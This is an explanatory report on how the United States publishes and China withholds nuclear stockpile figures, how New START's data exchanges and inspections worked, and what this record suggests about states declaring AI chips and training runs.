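# US disclosure and Chinese secrecy about nuclear stockpiles, and what they predict about declaring AI compute

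## What a state can disclose about its arsenal, and the question this raises for AI

The United States has published the size of its nuclear stockpile, but China never has. The latest US figure is 3,748 warheads as of September 2023, released in 2024 by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy that builds and maintains US warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620. They work at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, and write the Nuclear Notebook, a series of public estimates that dates back to 1987.

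Chinese officials neither confirm nor correct such estimates. In China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026), a defence ministry spokesperson responds to a finding by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that the arsenal is still expanding. He says China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" but gives no number. Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) reports that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

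Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem. Proposals to limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems often start from the computer chips those systems depend on, and usually need somebody to report how many chips a country has or what its developers have done with them. The nuclear record offers decades of evidence on how Washington and Beijing respond to such requests. Readers need some terms to interpret it correctly, because the question "how many nuclear weapons does a country have?" has several right answers.

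### Warheads, launchers and the stockpile

A warhead is the device that explodes. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *A Starter Glossary of Nuclear Terms* defines a nuclear weapon as a warhead plus a delivery system (a missile, submarine or bomber). The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020 [Revised]* (2020) divides the delivery system into the platform that holds the weapon, such as a B-2 bomber, and the vehicle that takes the warhead to its target, such as a cruise missile. Arms control mostly deals with launchers, which are the silos, road vehicles, submarine tubes and aircraft from which nuclear weapons are launched or dropped.

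Counting launchers does not give a count of warheads. The United States has 400 land-based intercontinental missiles, each with a single warhead. Its submarines can have up to 240 missiles in service, and *World nuclear forces*, the chapter on nuclear arsenals in SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), estimates that these carry about 970 warheads, or four to five per missile. The mismatch is most extreme for China, which had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia in January 2026, according to the same chapter, but an estimated stockpile about a sixth the size of the American one.

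The stockpile is the set of warheads in military custody, both active and inactive. NNSA calls a warhead active if it is ready for use, has to be available at short notice, or serves as a spare. Active warheads have bottles of tritium installed. Tritium is a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion, and technicians have to replace it because it decays over the years. Inactive warheads are stored in a depot with the bottles removed. The 3,748 includes both kinds but not retired warheads, which no longer function and have been removed from their delivery platforms. Retired warheads stay largely intact until workers take them apart, and only then does NNSA call them dismantled.

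*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US stockpile held about 3,700 warheads in early 2026. Some 1,770 of these count as deployed: 400 on land-based missiles, roughly 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases at home and about 100 tactical bombs at air bases in Europe. The other 1,930 are in reserve. American planners call this reserve a hedge because the military could load many of these warheads onto missiles and aircraft if a weapon type failed or relations with a rival worsened. Another 1,342 or so are retired and awaiting dismantlement, which brings the total inventory to about 5,042. A speaker can therefore truthfully give the size of the arsenal as 1,770 or 5,042, depending on whether they want it to seem small or large.

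"Deployed" can be defined in different ways. The last figure the United States declared under New START, its 2010 arms control treaty with Russia, was 1,419 deployed warheads in March 2023. Most of the difference between 1,419 and 1,770 comes from the treaty's counting rules, which counted each bomber as one warhead and excluded the bombs in Europe.

The number of retired warheads is the least settled figure. NNSA said in its 2024 release that approximately 2,000 warheads were awaiting dismantlement, while Kristensen and Korda estimated 1,477 for January 2025. The United States dismantled 69 warheads in fiscal year 2023. At a similar pace, the number awaiting dismantlement could not have fallen by about 500 in a matter of months, so either the official figure is heavily rounded or the outside estimate is too low.

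### Publication, data exchange and observation

The figures above reached the public by different routes, and the route matters as much as the figure.

When a state publishes a number, it releases it to everyone by choice, without inspection, and takes on no duty to publish again. The United States has stopped and restarted its releases more than once since 2010 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). France announced in early 2026 that it would no longer give figures for its arsenal. In 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads and said it would stop disclosing its warhead numbers, so outsiders could no longer confirm an increase just as one became likely.

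A state that publishes also chooses the level of detail. NNSA gives yearly totals for the stockpile and for dismantlement, but for shorter-range weapons it reports only a decline of more than 90 percent since 1991. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a policy white paper from China's State Council Information Office, describes nuclear transparency as voluntary and holds that openness about intentions and policies, rather than numbers, has the most practical value. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that the white paper does not discuss how many weapons China needs or acknowledge the buildup.

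Outsiders can do little to check a published total because they cannot enter storage sites and count the warheads. At best, they can compare it with their own earlier estimates. Before the 2024 release, Kristensen and colleagues had estimated the US stockpile at 3,708 warheads, 40 fewer than the official figure. The close match is reassuring, but it is a weaker test than it appears because their US estimates rely heavily on earlier official data.

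In a data exchange, a treaty obliges each party to give the other itemised figures at set times, often in confidence. This is the only one of these routes that binds a state, and New START is the main example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties exchanged data twice a year and inspected each other's bases. Before the arrangement broke down, they carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications.

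A declaration is a formal statement by a state or company of what it holds or has done, and inspection affects how far others can trust it. Anyone checking a declaration needs to know whether the listed items are as stated, which arms controllers call correctness, and whether the list leaves anything out, which they call completeness. An inspector who visits a declared base and looks at a missile is testing correctness. Completeness is harder to check because nobody can inspect a site they have not heard of, so each side relied on its own satellites and other sensors, which treaties call national technical means.

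But the binding route, New START, covered only deployed long-range forces. It left out the reserve and shorter-range weapons, so it never produced a stockpile total for the United States or Russia. China was not a party. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which soon made its compliance harder to verify. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the treaty's 1,550-warhead limit during 2024, and thought it may have gone slightly over for part of the year. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

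Outsiders can also observe an arsenal without the state's permission. Governments use their own satellites and intelligence services, and private analysts buy commercial images. Observation places no obligation on the observed state, but that state cannot end it with an announcement. It can only try to hide its arsenal, which is hard to do with silos, submarines and air bases. Warheads are easy to hide, so observers infer them from the launchers and buildings they can see.

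How far an observer's claim can be checked depends on who makes it. Anyone can buy the satellite image behind a private analyst's claim and dispute the reading, but governments usually release intelligence estimates without the evidence. In March 2026 US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces, stated that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads. The US government had not disclosed its estimate of the Russian total in more than three decades. Kristensen and colleagues then raised their own count of Russia's shorter-range weapons to bring it closer to the official one, and arrived at a stockpile of 4,400. The two figures now roughly agree, but they are not independent. The same analysts warn that official and private reports can draw on each other in this way without the reader noticing.

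### American, Russian and Chinese holdings in 2026

The table compares what each state has declared with what others estimate. The 2026 figures come from Kristensen and Korda, who describe them all as approximate.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile, by the state's own account | 3,748 in September 2023 (official) | No figure | No figure |
| Stockpile, by US government assessment | – | About 4,600 in March 2026 (official US estimate) | Low 600s in December 2025 report (official US estimate) |
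| Stockpile, January 2026 | 3,700 (estimate) | 4,400 (estimate) | 620 (estimate) |
| Deployed warheads, last treaty declaration | 1,419 in March 2023 (official) | 1,549 in September 2022 (official) | Not a party |
| Deployed warheads, January 2026 | 1,770 (estimate) | 1,796 (estimate) | 34 (estimate) |
| Reserve warheads, January 2026 | 1,930 (estimate) | 2,604 (estimate) | 586 (estimate) |
| Retired warheads, January 2026 | 1,342 (estimate) | 1,020 (estimate) | None (estimate) |

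The table has no government figure more recent than September 2023, and no Chinese government figure at all. The Notebook's researchers have relatively high confidence in their American estimates, less in their Russian ones and the least in their Chinese ones. The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is especially uncertain because it depends partly on what US officials have said privately about submarine patrols.

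Competent analysts can disagree even about Russia, which exchanged data under New START for more than a decade. *Current status*, a separate running tally of Russian strategic forces, lists about 1,530 warheads on 575 deployed launchers for January 2026, about 270 fewer warheads than Kristensen and Korda estimate. Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting bomber weapons. Subtracting missile warheads from the tally leaves fewer than 60 for bombers, or about one per aircraft, while Kristensen and Korda count around 200 weapons at bomber bases. The rest comes from different judgements, mainly about submarines, to which the tally assigns 544 warheads and Kristensen and Korda assign 704. Treaty data used to limit such disagreements, which will probably widen now that the data have stopped.

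### The same question about AI compute

AI compute means both the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. A training run is the process of building a model by performing calculations on data, often over weeks or months. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations performed, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A run on 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second for 90 days totals about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

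Half as many chips running for twice as long would reach the same total compute, so a declaration of chips and a declaration of training runs can't replace each other. Chips resemble warheads in that an owner has a certain number of them in particular buildings on a given date. A training run is an event, and once it ends, the chips are used for other work.

The question is whether the United States or China would declare the AI chips in its territory or the large training runs its developers carry out. The answer depends largely on who would receive the declaration. A government could publish a figure, as NNSA did with the 3,748 warheads, or it could give the other government an itemised list in confidence, as under New START, or report to an international body. A government that would never publish a figure might still agree to share a list in confidence.

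The level of detail in a declaration matters just as much. A single national total of chips would reveal roughly as much as a stockpile figure does. A list by site and chip type would tell both inspectors and military planners far more. A state declaring training runs would have to decide how large a run must be to count, whether to report it before or after it happens, and whether to give its location and purpose as well as its size in FLOP.

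Governments own their warheads and know how many they have, but companies own most AI chips and conduct most large training runs. A government that wanted to declare either would first have to collect the numbers from those companies. If it declared nothing, other countries could still find its data centres from above, much as analysts find silos, but they would have to infer what was running inside.

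## How the United States releases its warhead total

No US law sets a deadline for the government to publish its warhead total. The number stays secret until the Energy and Defense departments both agree to release it, and they decide on each year's total separately. They have published totals for every year up to 2023, though in recent years they usually refused at first.

### The legal route to a release

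The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes secrecy the default for nuclear weapons information, whereas in most other fields information is secret only once an official has decided that it needs protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which implements the Act, officials presume that new information about the design, manufacture or use of a nuclear weapon is secret until the Energy Department's classification director has ruled on it. The legal term for this category of information is Restricted Data.

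The stockpile total belongs to a second category, Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, information in this category is still secret. The two departments move information here from the first category once they agree that it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and that they can protect it much like ordinary defence secrets.

Both departments have to approve the release of anything in this second category. Under the Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42*), the president decides if they disagree. In practice, a joint committee called the Formerly Restricted Data Declassification Working Group handles the requests. Its decisions can be hard to predict. According to the National Security Archive's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015), the committee released the numbers of nuclear weapons that Navy surface ships carried during the Cold War but turned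 down a closely related historical request.

Ordinary secrets can be declassified automatically on a set date, and a requester can appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. Neither provision applies to the stockpile total. The Energy and Defense departments make the final decision on appeals against their own refusals.

Members of the public can still propose in writing that the departments declassify something, with or without giving a reason, but the regulation sets no deadline for an answer. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has filed such petitions for years, mostly through Steven Aftergood, who directed its project on government secrecy until 2021. Officials told FAS to make a separate request for each past fiscal year and said they would not consider requests for future years, according to FAS's *Size of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Remains Classified*. The official totals are dated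 30 September because the American fiscal year ends that day.

Officials must weigh seven points when they consider a release. Some concern harm, such as whether publication would help an enemy counter an American weapon, help a terrorist group build a nuclear weapon, or damage foreign relations. Others favour openness, such as whether the information would benefit public discussion, or is already so widely known that secrecy would make the classification system look unreliable. Officials are not allowed to keep something secret just to avoid embarrassment. Their letters refusing to release the stockpile total have not explained how they weighed these points.

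### Secrecy until 1993 and the first full history in 2010

The United States published no total while its arsenal was growing. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, and the public learned that number 43 years later. As early as 1949, FAS, whose founders had helped build the first atomic bombs, was pressing for more openness about the stockpile.

The rules loosened after the Cold War. In 1992 Congress allowed the president to publish stockpile data if the United States and the former Soviet states agreed to reciprocal releases. In December 1993 the Energy Department published the yearly totals up to 1961 without any matching Russian release, and Congress repealed the 1992 clause the following year.

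Accounts differ on when the government first disclosed a total for any year after 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* describes a table, declassified in 1996, that included stockpile numbers up to 1994, total explosive power, and the numbers of warheads built and retired. But Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Blocks Declassification of 2018 Nuclear Stockpile*, says the government disclosed no such total until 2010. His account fits better with the Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, the fact sheet that accompanied the 2024 release, which attributes the figures before 1962 to the 1993 disclosure and lists the rest itself.

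In May 2010 the Defense Department announced that the stockpile had held 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. The Obama administration also published the yearly totals since 1962 and the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1994. A senior defence official told reporters that the aim was to set a model for other countries to follow, according to a later appeal to the Pentagon by the Federation of American Scientists.

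Some accounts, including the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, give the 2009 total as 5,112, but the official table and earlier FAS articles give 5,113. The 5,112 is probably a mistake, because the sentence containing it also misdates the release to 2011 and says the FAS estimate was off by 13 warheads, the same difference FAS had previously reported for 5,113.

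After the 2010 release, the current total soon became secret again. The Pentagon rejected a request for it from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records. FAS appealed and also petitioned for the total's release. After that, officials released the totals one year at a time. The practice continued under the Trump administration, which in March 2018 granted a request for the September 2017 figure of 3,822 warheads, according to FAS's *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified* (2018).

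### Refusals and late releases since 2019

FAS petitioned for the next figure in October 2018. The Energy Department's refusal letter, sent in April 2019, gave no reason. Aftergood learned that the Defense Department had objected to the release and the Energy Department had not. The president could have settled the disagreement in favour of release, but the refusal stood. When the number came out, it was 3,785 warheads, 37 fewer than the year before, so the administration had not been hiding an increase.

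The working group turned down another petition in late 2020, again without giving reasons. No account has emerged of what position each of the two departments took on it. In *Trump Administration Again Refuses To Disclose Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Size*, the Federation of American Scientists called on the incoming Biden administration to reverse the policy.

In October 2021, the Biden administration disclosed a stockpile of 3,750 warheads as of September 2020 and released the totals for the two missing years. Aftergood had petitioned in March 2021, but the Federation of American Scientists had received no formal reply when the number was released, according to its article *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*.

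The new openness lasted less than a year. Observers expected Secretary of State Antony Blinken to announce the next total at a conference in August 2022, but he gave only a percentage decline since 1967. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* attributes this to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which is plausible but only a guess. The departments then rejected two petitions in 2023 and a third in February 2024, adding in the third letter that they would notify FAS if they later decided differently. FAS wrote to President Biden in March, and in July the administration released the figures for all three years, including the 3,748 for September 2023.

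| Total as of 30 September | Warheads | First response | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,822 | Granted | March 2018 |
| 2018 | 3,785 | Refused, April 2019 | October 2021 |
| 2019 | 3,805 | Withheld | October 2021 |
| 2020 | 3,750 | Refused, late 2020 | October 2021 |
| 2021 | 3,713 | Refused, spring 2023 | July 2024 |
| 2022 | 3,768 | Refused, June 2023 | July 2024 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | Refused, February 2024 | July 2024 |

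The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, appears to have released no newer total. In February 2026, Kristensen and colleagues still gave September 2023 as the date of the latest official total. No refusal has become public, so it is unclear whether officials have rejected a petition or not acted.

### What a release contains

The 2024 fact sheet offers little beyond the yearly totals for the stockpile and for dismantlement and a round figure for retired warheads.

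The dismantlement numbers matter because warheads removed from the stockpile can remain intact. In fiscal year 2007 the stockpile fell by 2,144 warheads, but workers dismantled only 545, so the number of intact retired warheads rose by about 1,600. The yearly figures also let outsiders check whether NNSA meets its commitments. In 2016 it said it would speed up dismantlement by 20 percent starting in fiscal year 2018, but the number of warheads dismantled fell from 354 in 2017 to 243 in 2018, and to 69 by 2023.

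A release does not break the total down by weapon type or give storage sites or the number of warheads on missiles and at bomber bases. Under the regulation, specific deployments and explosive yields are presumed to be secret. The missing details limit what outsiders can learn from a change in the total. When the 2021 release showed that the stockpile had grown by 20 warheads in fiscal year 2019, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) could only guess at the cause. They first suggested a new low-yield submarine warhead, the W76-2, and later added that the military might have taken some retired warheads back. The stockpile rose again in fiscal year 2022, by 55 warheads. By 2024, FAS attributed such changes to warheads leaving the stockpile for refurbishment and later returning.

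Dismantlement has been too slow to explain the gap between the official figure of about 2,000 retired warheads in 2024 and the outside estimate of 1,342 for early 2026. The gap seems to come from the estimate's starting figure. In 2021 FAS started from the 2,500 retired warheads that Secretary of State John Kerry had reported for September 2014. By September 2020, another 967 warheads had moved from the stockpile to the retired group, and workers had dismantled 1,432. That left 2,035 retired warheads, close to the official figure of about 2,000.

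Carrying the same sum forward to September 2023 leaves about 1,630, because workers dismantled another 405 warheads while the stockpile shrank by only two. Yet the official figure in the 2024 release was still about 2,000. FAS accepted it at the time and said its own estimate of 1,336 had been too low because dismantlement had slowed more than expected. But its later estimates were lower again, at 1,477 for January 2025 and 1,342 a year later. They differ by 135, exactly the average number of warheads dismantled per year from 2021 to 2023. Kristensen and colleagues state only that they relied on official timelines and recent dismantlement rates, but the match suggests that they subtract a yearly average from a starting figure closer to 1,630 than to 2,000.

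The government may have repeated a round number from 2021 without updating it. The sum may also miss some warheads, since more can enter and leave the stockpile than the net change shows. If the official figure of 2,000 was right for September 2023, about 1,700 retired warheads would have remained in early 2026. The estimate of 1,342 is therefore better read as the low end of a range.

### The argument over releasing the total

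Supporters argue that releasing the figures reassures other countries. In its March 2024 letter to Biden, FAS wrote that the stockpile and dismantlement figures together show that the United States is not secretly building up its arsenal. Without them, rivals are more likely to plan for the worst case, which can feed an arms race.

Geller (2021), in *Why Did US Declassify Size of Its Nuclear Stockpile?*, doubts that the figures reassure rivals. Geller was then a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation. She argues that Russia and China already know the US arsenal can only shrink, because the United States currently has no capacity to produce new nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable objection, although the figures released two days before her article included a rise of 20 warheads in 2019. A rival also has to take the published total on trust. The figures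 probably do reassure rivals a little, more through the long run of consistent data than through any single number.

Credibility abroad is a stronger argument for disclosure, because secrecy has done visible harm. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and American diplomats regularly use the stockpile figures to defend their country's record. In May 2023 the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies praised the United States, France and Britain for publishing data on their arsenals. On 6 June the American ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Bruce Turner, had to use figures from 2020 at a session on nuclear transparency. That same day, the Energy and Defense departments rejected the FAS petition for the 2022 total.

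The usual objection is that other countries have not followed the American example. An official told Aftergood in 2019 that the Pentagon had hoped they would, but that Russia had not become more open. The official said the Pentagon also wanted more openness from China because the world was no longer bilateral. Geller makes the same complaint about Russia and China. The complaint accurately describes both countries, and FAS concedes that it does not expect either to follow the American example soon.

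The US example may have influenced allies more. Britain and France disclosed more about their arsenals after 2010, and FAS believes that the first Trump administration's secrecy later made it politically easier for Britain to disclose less. The timing fits, but FAS offers no direct evidence that American policy caused either change.

Reciprocity is also an odd test for a release that gives up little. Congress made it a condition in the 1992 clause and then dropped it, and it is not among the seven points that officials are to weigh under the regulation. FAS argues that the United States publishes the number partly for its own citizens and can't criticise Chinese and Russian secrecy convincingly while practising it. That won't persuade someone who sees disclosure as a bargaining chip, because a state that releases information without getting anything in return has less to trade. But the United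 States has already published its totals up to 2023, so withholding another year's total would give it little more to trade.

There is little evidence for the claim, also made by opponents, that disclosure gives adversaries a military advantage. A national total doesn't show where the warheads are or how well they work, and FAS argues that publication has not hurt the United States or its allies. Even Geller, who called the 2021 release unnecessary, thought it probably did little harm. The government eventually published every total from 2018 to 2023 that it had at first withheld, which suggests that officials did not consider the numbers very dangerous.

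The remaining argument for release is about domestic debate. Aftergood admits that the total was never much of a secret, since FAS estimates came fairly close to it, but he argues that classification does harm by preventing officials from discussing the number or answering questions about it in public. The regulation supports his argument, because it forbids people with access to classified nuclear information from confirming or correcting what they read about it in the open literature. American officials therefore have to treat outside estimates of their own stockpile for the years since 2023 much as Chinese officials treat estimates of theirs.

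### A discretionary habit

Kristensen and colleagues write that publication "largely depends upon the whims of the administration in power". The record supports this, but which party held office explains little of the variation. Trump's first administration granted one request to release the total and refused the next. Biden's released the total in its first year, withheld it for most of the next three, and released it again six months before leaving office. The departments reversed themselves without a change in the law. Both times they lifted the secrecy, in 2021 and 2024, they did so after a political push rather than a successful legal appeal.

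An administration can withhold the newest warhead total, but it cannot take back the totals already published, and a later administration can release the missing ones. So far, the government has filled each gap in the record within about three years. The gap that opened after September 2023 is now about that long, and the government has no obligation to fill it.

The petition route is less secure than it was. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out a rule under which the regulation containing the petition procedure would expire in July 2031 unless the secretary of energy extended it. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after public objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim remains open, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulation expired, the Atomic Energy Act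 would still let the two departments release a total whenever they agreed to, but outsiders would lose the formal procedure for requesting one.

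## How the New START data exchange worked

New START required the United States and Russia to give each other an itemized list, twice a year, of their long-range nuclear forces and where they were. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010, and it was in force from 5 February 2011 until 5 February 2026, but inspections stopped in 2020 and most of the data exchange stopped in 2023.

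### The limits and the counting rules

The treaty text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, set three limits for each side to meet by February 2018:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers, deployed or not, with each bomber counting as a launcher

Both countries announced that they had met the limits on time. A missile in a working launcher counted as deployed, and an empty silo counted as a non-deployed launcher. The third limit included empty launchers because a country could otherwise have kept hundreds in reserve and refilled them after leaving the treaty.

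*Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government wrote for the Senate, defines a "warhead" as a unit of account rather than a physical item. For missiles, the count was close to the actual number of warheads, because each side counted the reentry vehicles mounted on its deployed missiles. A reentry vehicle is the casing that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere, and it holds only one. The 1991 START treaty was cruder because it assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of what an individual missile carried.

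New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry as many as 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The negotiators chose this rule because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons on board would have given zero. The American analysis justifies the low count by arguing that bombers are too slow for a first strike.

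### Six months of data

The two governments began by building a shared database. Within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, each sent the other a full list of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, arranged by base. The list also covered the places where non-deployed missiles might be, such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. It gave the dimensions of each type of missile and the location of silos to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, a little under two kilometres. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, made up of letters and numbers, that its owner could not reuse.

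Each side then replaced its whole list every six months. Each new list gave its forces as of 1 March or 1 September and had to reach the other side within about 30 days.

Between updates, the parties sent notifications. Suppose an American crew lifted a Minuteman III, the US land-based missile, out of its silo for maintenance in April. The missile and the silo became non-deployed, and the United States had five days to report the change, with the date, the location and the missile's identifier. The American total under the 700 limit fell by one. The total under the 800 limit stayed the same because the empty silo still counted as a launcher. The warhead total fell too, but Russia would learn the new number only from the September update, since the five-day rule didn't apply to warheads.

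Some notifications had to come before the event. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk plant where it builds them, and American satellites could then watch it leave. The identifier let US officials follow the same missile on paper from the factory to its base, and later to its destruction. The messages followed highly standardised forms, which the US Department of Defense has published. The form for a prototype missile has fields for its length and diameter to the nearest centimetre.

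The two countries sent these messages through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of permanently connected offices, one in each country. By 1 February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. The more familiar total of 25,017 comes from a 2022 State Department count. By either count, the two countries together sent about six messages a day for twelve years.

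### Short-notice inspections

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year to check the other's data. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were for places such as storage depots and former bases, where inspectors checked non-deployed missiles or confirmed that a site was no longer in use.

Before inspecting a missile base, the inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but it did not name the base. The inspectors named it within four hours of landing. The host then had one hour to freeze activity there. During the freeze, nobody could open a silo door, work on reentry vehicles or move out anything large enough to hold a missile. The host had up to 24 hours to bring the team to the base, but the freeze limited what it could change in that time.

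At the base, the escorts gave the inspectors a written statement of how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile only after receiving this statement, and the host had to let them count the reentry vehicles on it. The host could cover the reentry vehicles to protect secrets, as long as their number remained obvious. The inspectors could use radiation detectors to check any object on the missile that the host declared non-nuclear. They could also look into a silo declared empty and read the identifiers on missiles in the maintenance area.

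One missile per visit is a small sample. If a country had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles and inspectors chose ten at random over a year, they would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. A few extra warheads could therefore have gone unnoticed for years, but cheating on a scale that mattered militarily would have carried a serious risk of detection.

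Inspectors could check whether a declaration was complete only at the sites the other side had listed, where they could look for undeclared missiles. Satellites watched the rest of the country, and the treaty forbade either party to interfere with them or to hide its forces from them, except for normal cover at missile bases. If inspectors had found a missile whose identifier was not in the database, they would have had evidence of a hidden stock.

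The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* reports that the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections by early 2021, none after 1 April 2020. The treaty allowed each country 18 a year, or 324 in total over the first nine years, so both seem to have used nearly every inspection they were entitled to. The United States judged Russia compliant every year until 2021.

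### What the public could see

Outsiders saw very little of this information. The treaty let either government publish each side's three totals, one for each treaty limit. To release anything more about the other country's forces, a government needed that country's agreement. Coordinates, site diagrams and identifiers stayed confidential unless both governments agreed to release them. Inspectors couldn't reveal what they had seen without permission from both governments, even after they left the job.

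A government had more freedom to release data about its own forces, and the United States did so. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* describes a fuller American release for September 2012. The release listed 449 deployed Minuteman missiles and 103 deployed missiles for the six submarines based in Georgia, but not how many warheads the Minuteman missiles carried.

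Russia's last public totals date from September 2022, when it declared 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, and 759 launchers in all. That put it one warhead below the limit. The United States was exactly at the limit of 800 launchers but well under the limits on warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers. The public could learn this from the published figures, while officials in Washington also knew which bases held Russia's missiles.

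### The American count for March 2023

The last American declaration shows how much the counting rules affect the total. The United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers as of 1 March 2023, about 350 fewer than the roughly 1,770 that Kristensen and colleagues count as deployed.

Their figure is from early 2026, but the force had changed little. SIPRI listed 400 land-based missiles in January 2023 and the same number three years later. SIPRI's January 2023 table is closer in date to the declaration, but it lists 3,508 warheads for American long-range forces. That total must include warheads in storage, because 800 of them are listed for the 400 land-based missiles, which carried only one each.

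The published totals don't show how many of the 662 were bombers. The United States counted 48 bombers in September 2020, so the table uses an assumed figure of about 50, with the remaining warheads attributed to missiles.

| | Treaty count, March 2023 | Deployed, early 2026 (estimate) | Including stored warheads, January 2023 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based and submarine missiles | About 1,370 | 1,370 | 2,720 |
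| Bombers | About 50 | 300 | 788 |
| Bombs in Europe | Not counted | 100 | Not included |
| Total | 1,419 | 1,770 | 3,508 |

The bombers account for about 250 of the 351 extra warheads. Kristensen and colleagues count the weapons stored at bomber bases, because crews could load them quickly, while the treaty counted the aircraft. Another 100 are the bombs in Europe, which are for shorter-range aircraft that the treaty did not cover.

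Kristensen and colleagues list treaty data among their sources, so the near-perfect agreement between their missile figures and the American declaration does not show that the declaration was accurate. Russian inspectors could have checked it, but they had not visited since 2020.

The treaty count could also fall without any disarmament. UPI (2023) described a significant drop from the March 2022 totals of 1,515 warheads and 686 deployed missiles and bombers. Nearly all of the drop had happened by September 2022, when the totals were 1,420 and 659, according to *New START data as of March 2023* (2023). That fall of 95 warheads and 27 missiles and bombers would roughly match one submarine unloading its 20 missiles, each with four or five warheads, while a few other missiles or bombers were out of service. This explanation is a guess, but routine maintenance regularly changes the totals in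 this way.

### What the treaty never covered

The treaty stopped tracking a warhead once a crew took it off a missile and put it in storage. The data exchange therefore did not cover the reserve, which makes up about half of the American stockpile.

This was a large gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that by reloading stored warheads, the United States could increase the number on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800 and could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Most of this would take many months or longer, but bombers could be loaded within days or weeks. The treaty's limit of 800 launchers did little to prevent such an increase, since the extra warheads would go on missiles and bombers already in service.

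The treaty also left out shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. When the Senate approved New START, it insisted that the government seek an agreement covering them, but successive administrations failed to get one. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained in February 2026 that the treaty had covered almost all deployed American weapons but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. His underlying complaint is fair, but the comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it sets deployed American weapons against Russia's whole stockpile, including its reserve.

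The treaty's definitions also did not cover two new long-range weapons that Russia has developed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo. The United States could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint committee that handled disputes, but it could not force Russia to declare the weapons.

### Suspension in 2023

The exchange broke down in stages. In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. The United States wanted to restart them in 2022 and announced a visit that August, but Russia declared all of its sites temporarily exempt from inspection. It argued that Western flight bans and visa rules kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, while American inspectors faced neither obstacle. The United States replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming.

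The treaty allowed temporary exemptions in exceptional cases, but the American analysis gives examples only of individual sites, such as an air base supporting a military operation or a facility damaged by a natural disaster. Exempting every site at once would have made the right to inspect meaningless, so the American objection seems stronger. In November 2022 Russia also called off a meeting of the joint committee, and in January 2023 the State Department found that both the exemption and the cancellation violated the treaty.

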